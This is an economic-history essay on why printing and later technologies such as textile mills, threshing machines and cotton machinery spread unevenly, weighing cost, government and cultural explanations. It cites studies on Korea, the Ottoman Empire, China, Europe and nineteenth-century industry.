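| | Latin alphabet | Korean syllables | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pieces needed | 100 | 2,350 | 10,000 |
| Days to set a page | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cost of the type, in coins | 200 | 4,700 | 20,000 |
| Saving per page, in coins | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Pages before type pays | 100 | 3,133 | 20,000 |
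| The same if wages double | 75 | 2,350 | 15,000 |

Alphabetic type pays for itself within one short book, while Chinese type takes a hundred books of 200 pages each. Higher wages favor type somewhat, because they raise the cost of carving woodblocks but not the price of metal. Allen makes the same argument about the spinning jenny, although in this example the number of characters matters far more than the wage.

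Reprinting strengthens the case for blocks. A Chinese printer could run off thirty copies, store the blocks and print thirty more when those had sold. A printer with type has to take the pages apart to reuse the pieces, so a second printing means setting everything again. In the example, a Chinese page printed on two occasions costs three coins with a block and four with type, before counting the cost of the type itself, so type never pays, however many books the firm produces. With an alphabet, two printings cost two coins a page with type and three with a block, so type is still cheaper.

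A printer using movable type can avoid resetting the text by printing a large first run, but then he has to guess how many copies he'll sell. Paper was about half the cost of producing a European book in the late fifteenth century, so overestimating was expensive. Müteferrika, for example, was left with unsold stock.

The same reasoning suggests that type would be worth using in China for very long works that nobody intended to reprint. In the 1720s the imperial court used bronze type to print only about sixty copies of an encyclopedia of 10,000 chapters. Travelling printers used wooden type to produce family histories for clans, which wanted a few copies once in a generation. Angeles also finds that the circumstances in which his model predicts movable type closely match the historical record. This is good evidence for a cost explanation, because a general attachment to tradition wouldn't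 predict these exceptions.

Angeles adds that woodblocks didn't make printing more expensive in China, so they can't explain why the Chinese produced fewer books than Europeans. Centralised censorship is another possible explanation. The legal scholar Ting Xu blames it for the slower spread of education and skills, in a paper that Medieval.eu summarises in *Medieval Manuscripts and Printed Books from China and Europe ca. 581–1840*. But a preference for wood over metal doesn't in itself show that a society was resisting new technology.

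### Korea had metal type and an alphabet

The number of characters can't be the whole explanation, because on that explanation alone Korea should have had a printing boom like Europe's, and it didn't. Hippe explains why Korea had metal type so early. In 1127 the Chinese government fled south from invaders and largely stopped supplying Korea with books. That year a struggle for the throne also destroyed part of the Korean royal library. The wood Chinese carvers preferred was scarce in Korea, but metal was plentiful and Koreans were skilled at working it. These are all changes in supply, demand or prices. The Korean government also wanted small numbers of many different titles for officials and students, which suits type better than blocks.

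King Sejong's alphabet of 1443 has 24 letters in its modern form. Korean writers group the letters into square blocks, one for each syllable, and printers used one piece of type for each block. Korean uses about 2,350 blocks, so the alphabet saved printers much less than Latin letters saved Gutenberg. On the invented figures above, type would still have paid for itself after sixteen books of 200 pages, which a busy commercial printer could have managed.

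Korea had no such printers, because the government kept metal type for itself and suppressed private use. Officials trained in Neo-Confucianism, the state philosophy of the dynasty that ruled from 1392, thought books were for moral education and disapproved of selling them. Educated Koreans also went on writing in classical Chinese, which King Sejong never meant his alphabet to replace. He wanted it to help ordinary people follow legal proceedings and to help officials agree on how to pronounce Chinese. Some of the elite objected even to this, warning that common people who could read might criticise the government. A later king, Yeonsangun, banned the alphabet for a time after someone used it to write an attack on him.

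Korea therefore shows that an alphabet and metal type weren't enough for printing to spread fast. We can't tell from Korea how much a true letter-by-letter system would have achieved, since Koreans didn't try one and the state would have controlled it anyway. Hippe gives most weight to government, and the comparison with Europe supports him. If one European ruler had monopolised printing, his neighbours would still have had printers, whereas a Korean at the royal foundry who wanted to go into business would have had to leave the country.

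Hippe is less reliable on the Ottomans. He treats the decree of 1485 as fact and mentions the doubts about it only in a footnote, so the evidence for his claim that governments stifled printing in both Korea and the Ottoman Empire comes mainly from Korea.

### What culture adds

Religious hostility to printing explains very little. Egyptian Muslims were printing texts from blocks as early as the tenth century, and one surviving print contains verses from the Qur'an. Some Christians were attached to manuscripts too. Greek monasteries and schools in the Ottoman Empire kept copying theological books by hand into the nineteenth century because they thought the editions printed in western Europe contained Catholic errors.

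Taste had more influence. Antoine Galland, a French scholar who had been in Istanbul in the 1670s, wrote that Muslims preferred manuscripts to the Medici Press's books even though manuscripts cost more. The preference was partly a reasonable judgement of quality, since the early European editions were full of mistakes. But calligraphy was also among the most admired Islamic arts. Müteferrika's customers had his books decorated by hand, and from his ninth title onward he printed an ornamental opening page.

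Lithography, which Germans invented in the 1790s, helps to separate the two. It prints from a drawing on stone, so it can reproduce a calligrapher's handwriting. Sabev says that Muslim readers found it far more pleasing than type, and Ottoman printers adopted it soon after its invention. Their readers evidently disliked how type made their script look, not printing itself, and lithography removed most of that problem within a few decades.

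Coşgel and colleagues present the legitimacy model as an alternative to vague claims about religious conservatism, but culture also matters more in the model than they admit. Religious scholars could help a sultan collect taxes only because his subjects believed them, and printing threatened the scholars only because people valued knowledge passed on orally by a teacher. The model takes these beliefs as given, so it can explain why a self-interested ruler might restrict printing in one century and permit it in another, but not why his power depended on religious scholars.

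The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Istanbul, where Jews and Muslims paid the same prices for paper and labour. Jewish printers there eventually produced about 800 works in Hebrew characters. They had advantages that Müteferrika lacked, including a simpler script, buyers abroad and craftsmen who had learned the trade in Spain. But Titleman writes that much of the money invested in these presses never earned a return. Wealthy patrons kept the presses running, including Esther Kira, who paid to print a historical chronicle in 1566.

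Rich Muslims also spent heavily on learning and endowed public libraries, but there is no record of any of them paying for a press before the 1720s. Prices can't explain that difference, because patrons weren't looking for a profit. The rules might explain part of it, if Muslims expected the sultan to refuse permission. The rest is probably cultural. Jews from Spain had grown up with printed law books and wanted them again in exile, whereas Ottoman Muslims had a working system of scribes, teachers and libraries and saw little wrong with it.

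## Why printing had different effects where it was adopted

By 1600, people in both Europe and China could buy a wide range of printed books. Europeans had been printing for about 150 years, and in that time western Christianity had split and some astronomers had abandoned Ptolemy's model. The Chinese had been printing for more than eight hundred years without a comparable break in religion or science.

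### Eisenstein and Johns

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing itself transformed European scholarship and religion. Scribes added new mistakes to each copy, but a printer could correct a text and then make hundreds of nearly identical copies. Scholars in different countries could then discuss the same page or diagram. They could also own more books, and an astronomer who had several authorities to compare would notice where they disagreed. Eisenstein also pointed out that readers could privately join a religious cause that nobody in their parish supported.

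Luther's success seems to support her, and printing probably helped his revolt to cross borders, but a religious revolt didn't need printing. The authorities burned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus and his writings in 1415. Hippe notes that Luther criticised the Church in similar ways a century later, but by then there were too many copies of his writings to burn. Yet Hus's followers defeated several crusades and won lasting concessions in Bohemia without printing.

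Adrian Johns, another historian, objects in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that print didn't make texts reliable. London booksellers pirated one another's titles, and printers altered texts as they set them. Readers could trust books only after people had found ways to vouch for them, such as the register in which the booksellers' guild recorded who owned each title. Even when copies were identical, people could still dispute what they said. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the astronomer John Flamsteed's star catalogue against his wishes, and Flamsteed later obtained about 300 copies and burned most of their pages.

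Luther's readers could not always trust the place of publication printed on a cover. Zhao (2023) mentions in *Rethinking “Distance From”* that printers falsified it so often that records exaggerate how much came from Wittenberg, Luther's own town.

Taken strictly, Eisenstein's argument implies that places with presses should have changed in similar ways. If Johns is right, the effects should have depended on how local people used the presses. Economists have tested these predictions by comparing European cities.

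### Presses and the growth of cities

*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) compares cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that didn't. The printing cities had grown no faster than the others in the fifteenth century. By 1600 they were about 21 percent larger than if they had grown at the other cities' rate, after allowing for differences in size, location, universities and political status.

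Printers may simply have picked cities that were about to grow. To deal with this, Dittmar uses each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. Casting good type took a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and for decades few people knew it except Gutenberg's associates and the apprentices they trained. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, for a reason that presumably had nothing to do with their prospects. The calculation has two steps:

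press by 1500 = *a* + *b* × log(distance from Mainz) + other features of the city

growth 1500–1600 = *c* + *d* × (press predicted by the first step) + other features

The second step compares cities by how likely they were to have a press, given their location, rather than by whether they had one. Dittmar's estimate of *d* is 0.58 on a logarithmic scale, or about 78 percent extra growth. This would mean printing accounted for about two-thirds of all city growth in the century, which is hard to believe.

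Nearly all of the advantage was in ports. A separate comparison suggests that ports with presses grew roughly four times as large by 1600 as they would have without them, while the effect inland was small and could have been zero. Only 16 ports in that comparison had presses, so the exact figure is unreliable. A plausible reason for the difference is that people in ports had more chances to make money from the commercial skills that printed books taught. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into trade. Over the following decades, printers issued hundreds of merchants' manuals that taught bookkeeping and how to work out interest, exchange rates and shares of profit.

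*New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) also finds that cities grew more where printers produced more business books. An earlier draft reports no robust link between growth and other kinds of printing.

### Presses and the Reformation

In a simple comparison, European cities with a press were slightly less likely to become Protestant than cities without one. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, traces this partly to the Church's early printing orders, which included indulgences and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Cities with a bishop were also more likely both to attract a press and to stay Catholic. After adjusting for such differences, Rubin finds that having a press by 1500 made a city 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. When Rubin uses distance from Mainz to predict which cities had a press, the estimates are 52 points by 1530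 and 29 points by 1600.

Zhao doubts that distance from Mainz can be used to measure the effect of printing. Presses had already spread across Europe by 1480, so nearness to Mainz is unlikely to have determined which cities had one by 1500. Cities also tend to resemble their neighbours, so distance from almost anywhere will seem to matter. Other economists had used distance from Wittenberg to predict which German cities became Protestant. When Zhao replaced Wittenberg with each of 25 other places, distance from 24 of them also appeared to predict it, and being closer to Rome seemed to make a city more Protestant.

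Dittmar had already tried five other starting points, including London and Venice, and only Mainz gave a clear effect on growth. This is only weakly reassuring, because most of the other estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Rubin's results also fit poorly with Dittmar's, because distance from Mainz had no relation to sixteenth-century growth in Rubin's sample, which covers only regions where some cities converted. The simpler estimates of 21 percent and 11 points are more believable, though they may still partly reflect where printers chose to settle.

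Rubin's figures also apply only where a city could realistically convert. Within modern borders, Italy had 56 printing cities by 1500 and Germany had 40, but no Italian city in Rubin's data became Protestant. The calculation leaves Italy out because the outcome did not vary there. Pettegree and Hall's *Reformation and the Book* similarly warns against assuming that what happened in Germany happened elsewhere.

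Access to Luther's ideas doesn't explain the pattern within Germany either. In Zhao's sample of 904 editions of Luther's pamphlets from 1517 to 1530, almost half came from printers more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg. Titles printed both within and beyond that distance usually appeared in both areas in the same year. Cologne was one of Germany's leading printing centres, yet it stayed Catholic. Elsewhere in the Empire, many city councils adopted the Reformation, and some of their members hoped to confiscate Church property.

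The number of printers in a city also mattered. Almost 40 percent of printing cities had only one firm. On the LSE Business Review blog, Dittmar and Seabold report that an additional firm lowered local book prices by 25 percent. They also find that Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers were competing just before Luther published his theses in 1517.

Cities with many printers may have differed in other ways, so Dittmar and Seabold also looked at what happened after a printer died. A death often broke up local price-fixing agreements and let new firms in, and its timing had little to do with the city's religious mood. They found the same pattern after these deaths.

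The likely reason is that councils gave printers steady work and at first opposed the reformers. A city's only printer might lose official orders by publishing Luther, but a firm without such orders had less to lose. In Basel, Adam Petri cornered the local market in Luther's works. In Strasbourg, Johann Grüninger was a committed Catholic, but his firm also printed Protestant works. His case is fairly clear evidence of an incentive overriding a belief, although that incentive depended on customers wanting to read Luther.

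### Who paid for science

*The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar 2019) uses payroll records from seven Italian universities. Before printers reached Italy in the 1460s, the median professor earned about as much as a skilled worker, but afterwards he came to earn twice as much. Professors of scientific subjects such as anatomy, astronomy and mathematics got the largest rises, and a professor's pay tended to jump after he published a scientific work.

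Scientific writers got little of their money from readers, because few people bought their books and pirates freely copied them. They benefited instead from the reputation their books brought them, as in Mokyr's market for ideas. Scientific activity grew most in cities that had printing, universities and rivalry between states. Universities and rival states had existed for centuries without doing much for science, so they weren't enough without the press.

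These results are preliminary, and other changes in Italy could have raised professors' pay. But their pay began to rise before the Reformation, so Protestantism can't have caused the increase. Italy therefore shifted toward science without a Reformation, which is hard to explain if printing pushed every society in the same direction.

### Books in late imperial China

Commercial publishing boomed in China from about the mid-sixteenth century. Firms in Nanjing, Suzhou and the Fujian town of Jianyang sold novels, almanacs, medical handbooks, model examination essays and route guides for merchants. They competed hard and pirated one another's books. Cheng Dawei, a former merchant, published a Chinese counterpart to the *Treviso Arithmetic* in 1592, and publishers reprinted his abacus manual for centuries.

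Chinese scholars also compared texts in the way Eisenstein said printing would let people do. In the late seventeenth century, Yan Ruoqu used passages from many old texts to show that a large part of the *Book of Documents*, one of the Confucian classics, was a forgery. He was willing to discredit scripture, and other scholars admired him for it, although Mokyr includes the Chinese among the societies held back by reverence for their founding thinkers. Yan and his followers applied the method mostly to ancient texts, and when they studied astronomy and mathematics, they were often trying to recover what the ancients had known.

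Who would employ scientists in Europe and China mattered more than any difference in demand for technical books. European scientists made their living from universities and courts. Europeans bought few scientific books too, so lower demand among Chinese readers is a weak explanation for printing's different effects.

China's political unity is a better explanation, especially for religion. The writer Li Zhi mocked conventional Confucians in *A Book to Burn* (1590). Officials arrested him in 1602, and he killed himself in prison. Publishers went on selling his books despite a ban, so the state couldn't control print much better than the pope could. But Li Zhi had no protector like the ruler of Saxony, who sheltered Luther. The religious teacher Luo Qing, an older contemporary of Luther, had his followers print his scriptures, which inspired sects that lasted for centuries. But no Chinese province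 could adopt Luo's teaching as its official religion, as German cities did with Luther's. China also had no church with a monopoly to lose, since Buddhists, Daoists and Confucians had long lived side by side.

A third explanation is that China had no competitive market for ideas in Mokyr's sense. Chinese printers competed as fiercely as German ones, so competition among publishers can't have been enough to give printing the effects it had in Europe. China had much less competition among employers of scholars. The emperors paid for useful science, employing Jesuit missionaries in the seventeenth century to correct the calendar and cast cannon, but no rival court was bidding for the same astronomers.

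### The examinations as culture and as incentive

The largest reward for learning in China was a post in the civil service. From the fourteenth century, candidates had to know the Four Books, a set of Confucian texts, with the approved commentaries of the philosopher Zhu Xi. Boys began memorising the Four Books at about six or seven. Those who passed the local examinations gained legal privileges and exemption from labour service. Every three years a few hundred men won the highest degree, which usually led to office. Far more were still preparing for the examinations, and publishers could count on selling them model essays.

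In 1637 Song Yingxing, who had repeatedly failed the highest examination, published an illustrated survey of Chinese technology, from growing rice to casting bells. His preface warned that the book had nothing to do with getting ahead in an official career and that ambitious scholars would toss it aside. It later became so rare in China that twentieth-century scholars had to recover it from Japanese copies. But publishers kept reprinting a huge work on drugs by Li Shizhen, who had also failed the examinations, because doctors and patients could use it.

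The government could also change what candidates studied. Examiners under the Ming dynasty sometimes asked about astronomy and the calendar. In the 1710s the Kangxi emperor, who enjoyed mathematics, forbade such questions, partly because events in the sky could cast doubt on his dynasty's right to rule. The ban gave candidates one less reason to learn astronomy.

The examinations were an institution, and also a strong incentive for a family with a clever son. Their content came from culture, particularly the belief that men who had absorbed the moral teaching of the classics would govern well. The examinations also shaped culture, because generations of boys spent their youth on the same books, and many presumably came to value them for more than the government jobs they could lead to.

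The Chinese government abolished the civil service examinations in 1905. The number of Chinese students in Japan, where they could study modern subjects, rose from several hundred in 1902 to roughly 8,000 in 1906. In *Farewell to Confucianism* (2019), the economist Ying Bai found that after 1905 districts with larger examination quotas sent more students to Japan and founded more modern firms. Many educated families evidently gave up the old curriculum once it no longer led to office.

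However, respect for study itself may have lasted. Ting Chen, James Kung and Chicheng Ma found in *Long Live Keju!* (2020) that people in places with more top graduates in imperial times still have more years of schooling today. This suggests that incentives explain which subjects people chose better than how much they valued study.

The examinations help to explain why so much talent and printing in China went into the classics, but this does not show that the examinations prevented a scientific revolution there. If the emperors had abolished them in 1600, scholars would still have had only one state to work for and few European-style universities.

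A European in 1500 who knew where all the presses were could have predicted that books would get cheaper and that more people would read. He would probably have been wrong about where religion would change, since Italy had more printing cities than Germany. To do better, he would have needed to know who paid the printers, which rulers stood to gain from a break with Rome, and what made a scholar's career. Forecasts of what people will do with AI need the same kind of information, which figures on access don't provide.

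## Evidence from factory machines and later technologies

Economists can test explanations of diffusion more precisely on later machines than on printing presses. By the nineteenth century, censuses, business surveys and newspaper advertisements recorded who was using machines and where, so economists can compare hundreds of towns or farms instead of a few civilisations. But the difficulties Voth lists for cultural explanations remain: cultural traits occur together, their effects are indirect, beliefs change slowly, and neighbours share them.

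In nineteenth-century Prussia, for example, Protestant districts were more developed than Catholic ones, but Protestants were also more literate, and the economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann concluded that literacy explained the difference. Beliefs also seldom change sharply in a single year, so economists can rarely test whether the number of machines jumped when beliefs did.

These problems make it easy to find correlations that explain little. The economists Anastasia Litina and Èric Roca Fernández found that regions with more solar eclipses are more developed today, and proposed that eclipses made people curious. Voth points out that Britain had few eclipses, while the Amazon had many and was not an early centre of technology.

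Most of the best tests compare places within one country, where people had the same laws and could hear of the same inventions. That makes any remaining differences in adoption easier to interpret, but such comparisons can't show why Britain industrialised before China.

### Skills and wages in the English counties

In the mid-eighteenth century, Gloucestershire dominated English wool manufacturing. A hundred years later its industry was a backwater, and the mills were in West Yorkshire. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) compares all 41 English counties to try to explain such reversals.

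They needed to know where skilled metalworkers lived before the mills spread, but no census from that time listed occupations in enough detail. So they used the 1851 census to find men over sixty who worked as mechanics or toolmakers, and grouped them by county of birth. Most of these men would have begun their apprenticeships in the late 1790s. Kelly and colleagues then estimated what share of each county's men worked in textiles in 1831:

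log(textile share) = 2.0 × log(mechanical skill) − 6.1 × log(farm wage in the 1760s) + 0.8 × log(size of nearby markets) + other terms

According to this equation, a county with 10 percent more mechanics than a similar county had a textile share about 21 percent higher. A county whose farm wages had been 10 percent higher had a share about 44 percent lower. The equation accounts for 70 percent of the variation between counties, and literacy, local banks and distance to coal added almost nothing to that. The result for coal isn't surprising, since early textile machines needed little power and often got it from water.

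The causation may also run the other way, with mills creating skilled mechanics. To check this, Kelly and colleagues used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, before most of the mills existed. Fees were lower where many masters competed for apprentices, so they roughly indicate how common such skills were. When the fees are used to help predict the number of mechanics, the estimated effect of skill rises to between 2.5 and 3.2.

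This is reassuring, but the number of watchmakers, gunsmiths and locksmiths barely predicted textile employment. Kelly and colleagues reply that craftsmen changed trades, and Lancashire clockmakers did help to build early spinning machines. But because those trades predict so little, the result depends on men who called themselves mechanics or toolmakers in 1851, when many of them would have been making machines for mills. Voth calls the measure clever but indirect.

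Allen argues that machines are profitable where labour is expensive, so the north's low wages before it industrialised look like a serious problem for his argument. Kelly and colleagues think poor soil kept northern wages low, so people there turned to manufacturing. As canals and better roads made transport cheaper, northern counties could buy food from elsewhere and specialise in manufacturing. By the 1830s, wages in the industrial north had overtaken those in the south.

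Voth defends Allen by saying that Allen's argument compares England with other countries rather than counties within England. The two findings are compatible if English wages were high enough to justify building a machine, and its owner then put it in a part of England where wages were lower. But nobody could have predicted where the mills would go by looking for the county with the highest wages.

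The importance of mechanics supports Mokyr's theory, but a skill isn't a belief, and Mokyr credits British skills mainly to apprenticeship. Kelly and colleagues add that cheap coal gave metalworkers heat, the navy bought anchors and instruments, and a prosperous middle class bought watches. Some of the skills were very old. Van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid find that the presence of watermills and the wrights who built them helps explain where English industry was located from the late thirteenth century until just before the Industrial Revolution. For a forecaster, a stock of skilled people is therefore closer to a natural resource than to an attitude, because it can take generations to build up, whatever people think of progress.

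### Threshing machines and the navy

Threshing, which separates grain from straw, took up about half of all labour on English farms between November and March. In the late eighteenth century, the Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine that raised output per worker about fivefold, but at first few farmers in southern England bought one. Britain was at war with France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815, and at the peak more than 350,000 men, or 10 to 14 percent of the adult male workforce, were in the army and navy.

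In *Fighting for Growth*, Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022) ask whether losing these men made farmers adopt machines. They divided England and Wales into about 2,600 equal-sized cells and used military records to find where recruits came from. They also located 4,875 farm machines, mostly through newspaper advertisements of farms for sale or to let. Places that had lost more men had more labour-saving machines.

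By itself, this correlation could mean that machines had put men out of work and driven them to enlist. Voth and colleagues therefore used the depth of the sea, which affected recruitment but had nothing to do with farming. Naval captains had to find their own crews, often by sending a boat ashore with a press gang, which forced men to serve. The largest warships anchored in water about 15 metres deep, so their boats could more easily reach places near deep water. Among places within 15 kilometres of the coast, those nearer deep water lost more men to the navy but no more to the army.

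In *Where have all the workers gone?*, Caprettini illustrates the method with Smithdon and Clackclose, two Norfolk farming districts 32 kilometres apart. Smithdon was 2.4 kilometres from deep water, and Clackclose was 39. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose, and Smithdon ended up with 14 labour-saving machines, compared with 7 in Clackclose.

Voth and colleagues found that naval recruitment had no clear effect on the adoption of turnip cutters and other machines for preparing animal feed. These machines didn't save labour, because farmers had done little of this work before. If farmers near deep water had simply been more open to new ideas, they should have bought more of these machines too. The finding is therefore strong evidence that an incentive explains their adoption of labour-saving machines.

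The size of the effect is less certain. In the simple comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in recruitment goes with a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in labour-saving machines. The method based on sea depth gives 0.57 to 0.92. Voth and colleagues think the simple estimate is too low because they had records for only about a third of the ships, and most entries didn't give a precise birthplace. The advertisements also miss machines on farms that never came up for sale or rent. The economist Raphaël Franck found ambiguous effects of labour shortages on adoption in nineteenth-century France, so the English result may not hold everywhere.

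Somebody had to build and mend the machines, and farmers responded more strongly to the loss of workers where at least two young men had trained in mechanical trades before the war. They also responded more strongly where there were local banks. But sea depth didn't determine where mechanics or bankers lived, so this part of the evidence is only a correlation. In a revised version, Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2026) say only that the effect of labour shortages appears larger where skills were abundant.

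Many farmers kept their threshers after the men came home and the labor shortage ended. Farm workers tried to reverse the change by smashing hundreds of the machines during the Swing riots of 1830, and some farmers went back to threshing by hand for a while. By the 1840s, counties with more threshers were also entering better ones in agricultural competitions. A temporary incentive can therefore have lasting effects, because people who have bought a machine learn to use and improve it.

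Scarce labour encouraged farmers to buy threshers, whereas textile mills grew in counties where labour had been cheap. One likely reason is that farmers had to thresh near where the grain grew and hire local workers, while mill owners could buy cotton from abroad and choose where to spin it. Local wages are therefore a better guide to adoption when the work can't move.

### Who subscribed to the Encyclopédie

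The tests on mills and threshers don't measure what people believed. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) comes closer by studying subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work of the French Enlightenment that described science, crafts and machines in detail. One of its publishers kept a list of subscriptions, including more than 7,000 in 193 French cities. The paper uses the number of subscriptions per head to measure how many people in each city took an interest in science and technology.

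Cities with more subscribers grew faster between 1750 and 1850, when France was industrialising. The link was weaker before 1750. Literacy was higher in richer places but didn't predict which of them would grow. A survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839 to 1847 suggests why. Firms in areas with many subscribers were more productive in industries where inventors were patenting many new techniques in Britain, but not in older industries.

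The firm survey is the best part of this evidence. Older industries did not benefit from being in areas with many subscribers, as they should have if those areas had simply been richer or better governed. The French Revolution provides another check. It replaced many of the country's institutions halfway through the period, yet subscriptions predicted growth both before and after it.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer don't claim that the books themselves made cities grow. Cities with scientific societies before 1750 bought more copies, as did areas where more Protestants had lived in 1670, so the educated elites were there before the books. Subscribers also tended to be wealthy, but the presence of noble families predicted growth only where there were also many subscribers, which suggests that wealth alone wasn't enough.

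This is less clearly evidence for culture. A manufacturer might buy the *Encyclopédie* because he believed in progress, or because he already knew enough chemistry to find it useful. Voth warns about such packages of belief and knowledge, and a list of subscribers can't separate the two.

Squicciarini's later paper *Devotion and Development* (2020) isolates the effect of a belief more successfully. It compares French districts by how strongly Catholic they were, which changed little over time. Devout districts were no less developed than others before about 1870. They fell behind between 1870 and 1914, when industry came to need workers with technical schooling and the Church opposed adding technical subjects to the primary curriculum. The economic harm appeared 10 to 15 years after religious schooling expanded, as the pupils reached working age. So the same belief had little economic effect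 until the technology changed, and then had a substantial one. The case also suggests that culture can delay a technology by affecting what children learn, even if no adult objects to it.

### Belief in progress in print

If a belief in progress helped cause the Industrial Revolution, it should have appeared before the factories. Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, look for it in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They use software to measure how much each work used the language of science, religion or political economy, and how much of its vocabulary expressed a belief in progress. Works that combined science with political economy became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment. From the eighteenth century, books about industry were also more progress-oriented than others.

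This fits Mokyr's view that a practical interest in improvement mattered more than abstract philosophy. But the paper's dates changed between versions. An earlier version, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2023), used 173,031 works and found that industrial books became more progress-oriented in the seventeenth century. It also dated the separation of scientific from religious language to the seventeenth century, whereas the published version dates it to the mid-eighteenth.

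The later dates weaken the case that belief came first. By the middle of the eighteenth century, steam engines were already pumping water out of English mines and trade in manufactured goods was growing, so writers may have become optimistic about industry because it was doing well. Voth reports that progress was most prominent as a topic in the 1840s and 1850s, when railways were spreading, which also looks like a response to success. A similar study of French, Dutch or Chinese books would help, because optimism can't explain Britain's lead if it rose just as early in countries that industrialised later.

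### The same machines in cotton mills around the world

In the nineteenth century, firms in many countries bought British machinery to make cotton yarn and cloth. Their workers did much the same jobs, such as joining broken threads and replacing full bobbins. The economic historian Gregory Clark compared these mills in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987) and found that in 1910 one New England worker did as much as 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German workers, or nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China.

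The machines ran at similar speeds everywhere. The main difference was how many each worker tended. An owner in Bombay paid roughly a sixth of English wages, but if he needed four or five times as many workers for the same output, he lost most of that advantage. With 4.5 times as many, his wage bill would have been 75 percent of the English one. If each of his workers had tended as many machines as an English worker did, it would have been 17 percent. Voth notes that profits in that case would have been enormous, and that investors would have had every reason to build mills in poor countries until those countries caught up.

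One explanation, based on Allen's theory, is that where labour is cheap and machines are expensive, it makes sense to put more people on each machine to keep it running. Clark accepts that this happened but calculates that it can't account for such large differences. He also rules out differences in technology, management and training. Some mills in India and China had British managers, and Bombay had been spinning cotton by machine since the 1850s, so many of its workers were experienced.

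Clark concludes that local culture determined how hard people worked. According to Voth, Clark thinks workers outside the West preferred to share the available jobs among many people, even if each of them earned little. Voth objects that Clark doesn't show they could have kept up the English pace if they had wanted to. The work took stamina and concentration, and many workers in India and China were poorly nourished.

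Many workers in New England's mills had come from countries such as Greece, Poland and Italy, and they looked after far more machines than workers in those countries did. If habits learned in childhood had fixed their pace, they should have kept working slowly. This doesn't rule out every other explanation, because unusually energetic people may have been more likely to emigrate, and immigrants probably ate better in America. But it suggests that workers in Greek mills were slow mostly because of something about Greece in 1910, not something Greeks took with them when they emigrated.

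Incentives could also explain the preference for sharing jobs. Susan Wolcott's *The Perils of Lifetime Employment Systems* (1994) compares Indian and Japanese mills in the 1920s and 1930s, when output per worker rose much faster in Japan. Indian mill workers were mostly men who expected to stay in the job for life. They went on strike to avoid running more machines each, because that would have put some of them out of work. Japanese mills mostly employed young women who would leave after a few years and so had less reason to resist. Wolcott's explanation doesn't require Indian workers to have had different values. It also explains how Japan, which was near the bottom in Clark's figures for 1910, could improve so quickly.

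Voth gives more weight to discipline. He quotes a nineteenth-century cotton manufacturer who said that a labourer who lays down his spade idles eighteen pence worth of capital, while a mill worker who leaves his post idles £100,000 worth. Early factory owners therefore punished lateness severely. Workers at Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire lost half a day's pay for arriving fifteen minutes late. Voth thinks European workers could adapt to this discipline because armies, churches and schools had spent centuries teaching people to obey. Prussia's school regulations of 1763, for example, required children to accept their beatings gladly.

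The timing doesn't fit the schooling explanation very well. Prussia made schooling universal long before Britain did, but Britain industrialised first. Squicciarini and Voigtländer cite an estimate that only 11 percent of British children were enrolled in primary school as late as 1855. The fines also suggest that English workers had not fully absorbed factory discipline, since owners wouldn't have needed such harsh rules for people who were already punctual. Clark later argued that workers wanted this discipline because it helped them earn more than they could have through self-discipline alone. That is possible, though few workers chose the rules.

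Cotton mills that bought the same machines didn't always get the same results. This doesn't establish that culture was the reason, because diet, job security and factory rules differed too. More than a century later, the best guess is that the differences had several causes and that workers' fear of losing their jobs was among the most important in India.

### How technologies have spread since 1800

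Studies of whole countries are less precise than studies of mills, but they cover many more technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries. On average, a technology arrived 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived faster than older ones. They calculated that differences in when countries adopted technologies account for at least a quarter of the differences in their income per person.

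Records of the first telephone or tractor in a country are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the curve that followed. In simplified form, their method and the one that Comin and Mestieri later used both rest on this relationship:

log(use of a technology) = intensity + common trend + curve(years since arrival)

The curve is steep in the first years after a technology arrives and then flattens. Suppose two countries each had ten telephones per thousand people in 1950. If the number was growing very fast in one country, telephones had probably arrived there recently. If the other country's number was growing no faster than the rest of the world's, telephones had probably been there for decades and people used them less. Comin and Mestieri used the shape of the curve to separate late arrival from low use, and found that arrival dates converged while intensity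 of use diverged.

Culture probably doesn't explain the shorter delays, since poor countries didn't become culturally similar to Britain or the United States between the steamship era and the mobile phone era. Cheaper transport, communication and equipment are more likely reasons. Culture could more plausibly explain the widening gap in intensity of use, though the gap alone isn't evidence that it does.

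An earlier paper by Comin and Hobijn, *Cross-Country Technology Adoption* (2004), looked for predictors of how quickly 23 industrial economies adopted new technologies. Adoption lags varied by decades even among advanced economies, as Henseke (2026) notes in *From Exposure to Adoption*, which draws on this research. The strongest predictors of speed were education, openness to trade, the type of government and whether the country had adopted the technology's predecessors. Adoption of predecessors is useful for forecasting even though it is unclear why it predicts speed. A country that was quick to adopt the telegraph may have been quick with the telephone because it already had the poles and the engineers, or because its people liked new technology.

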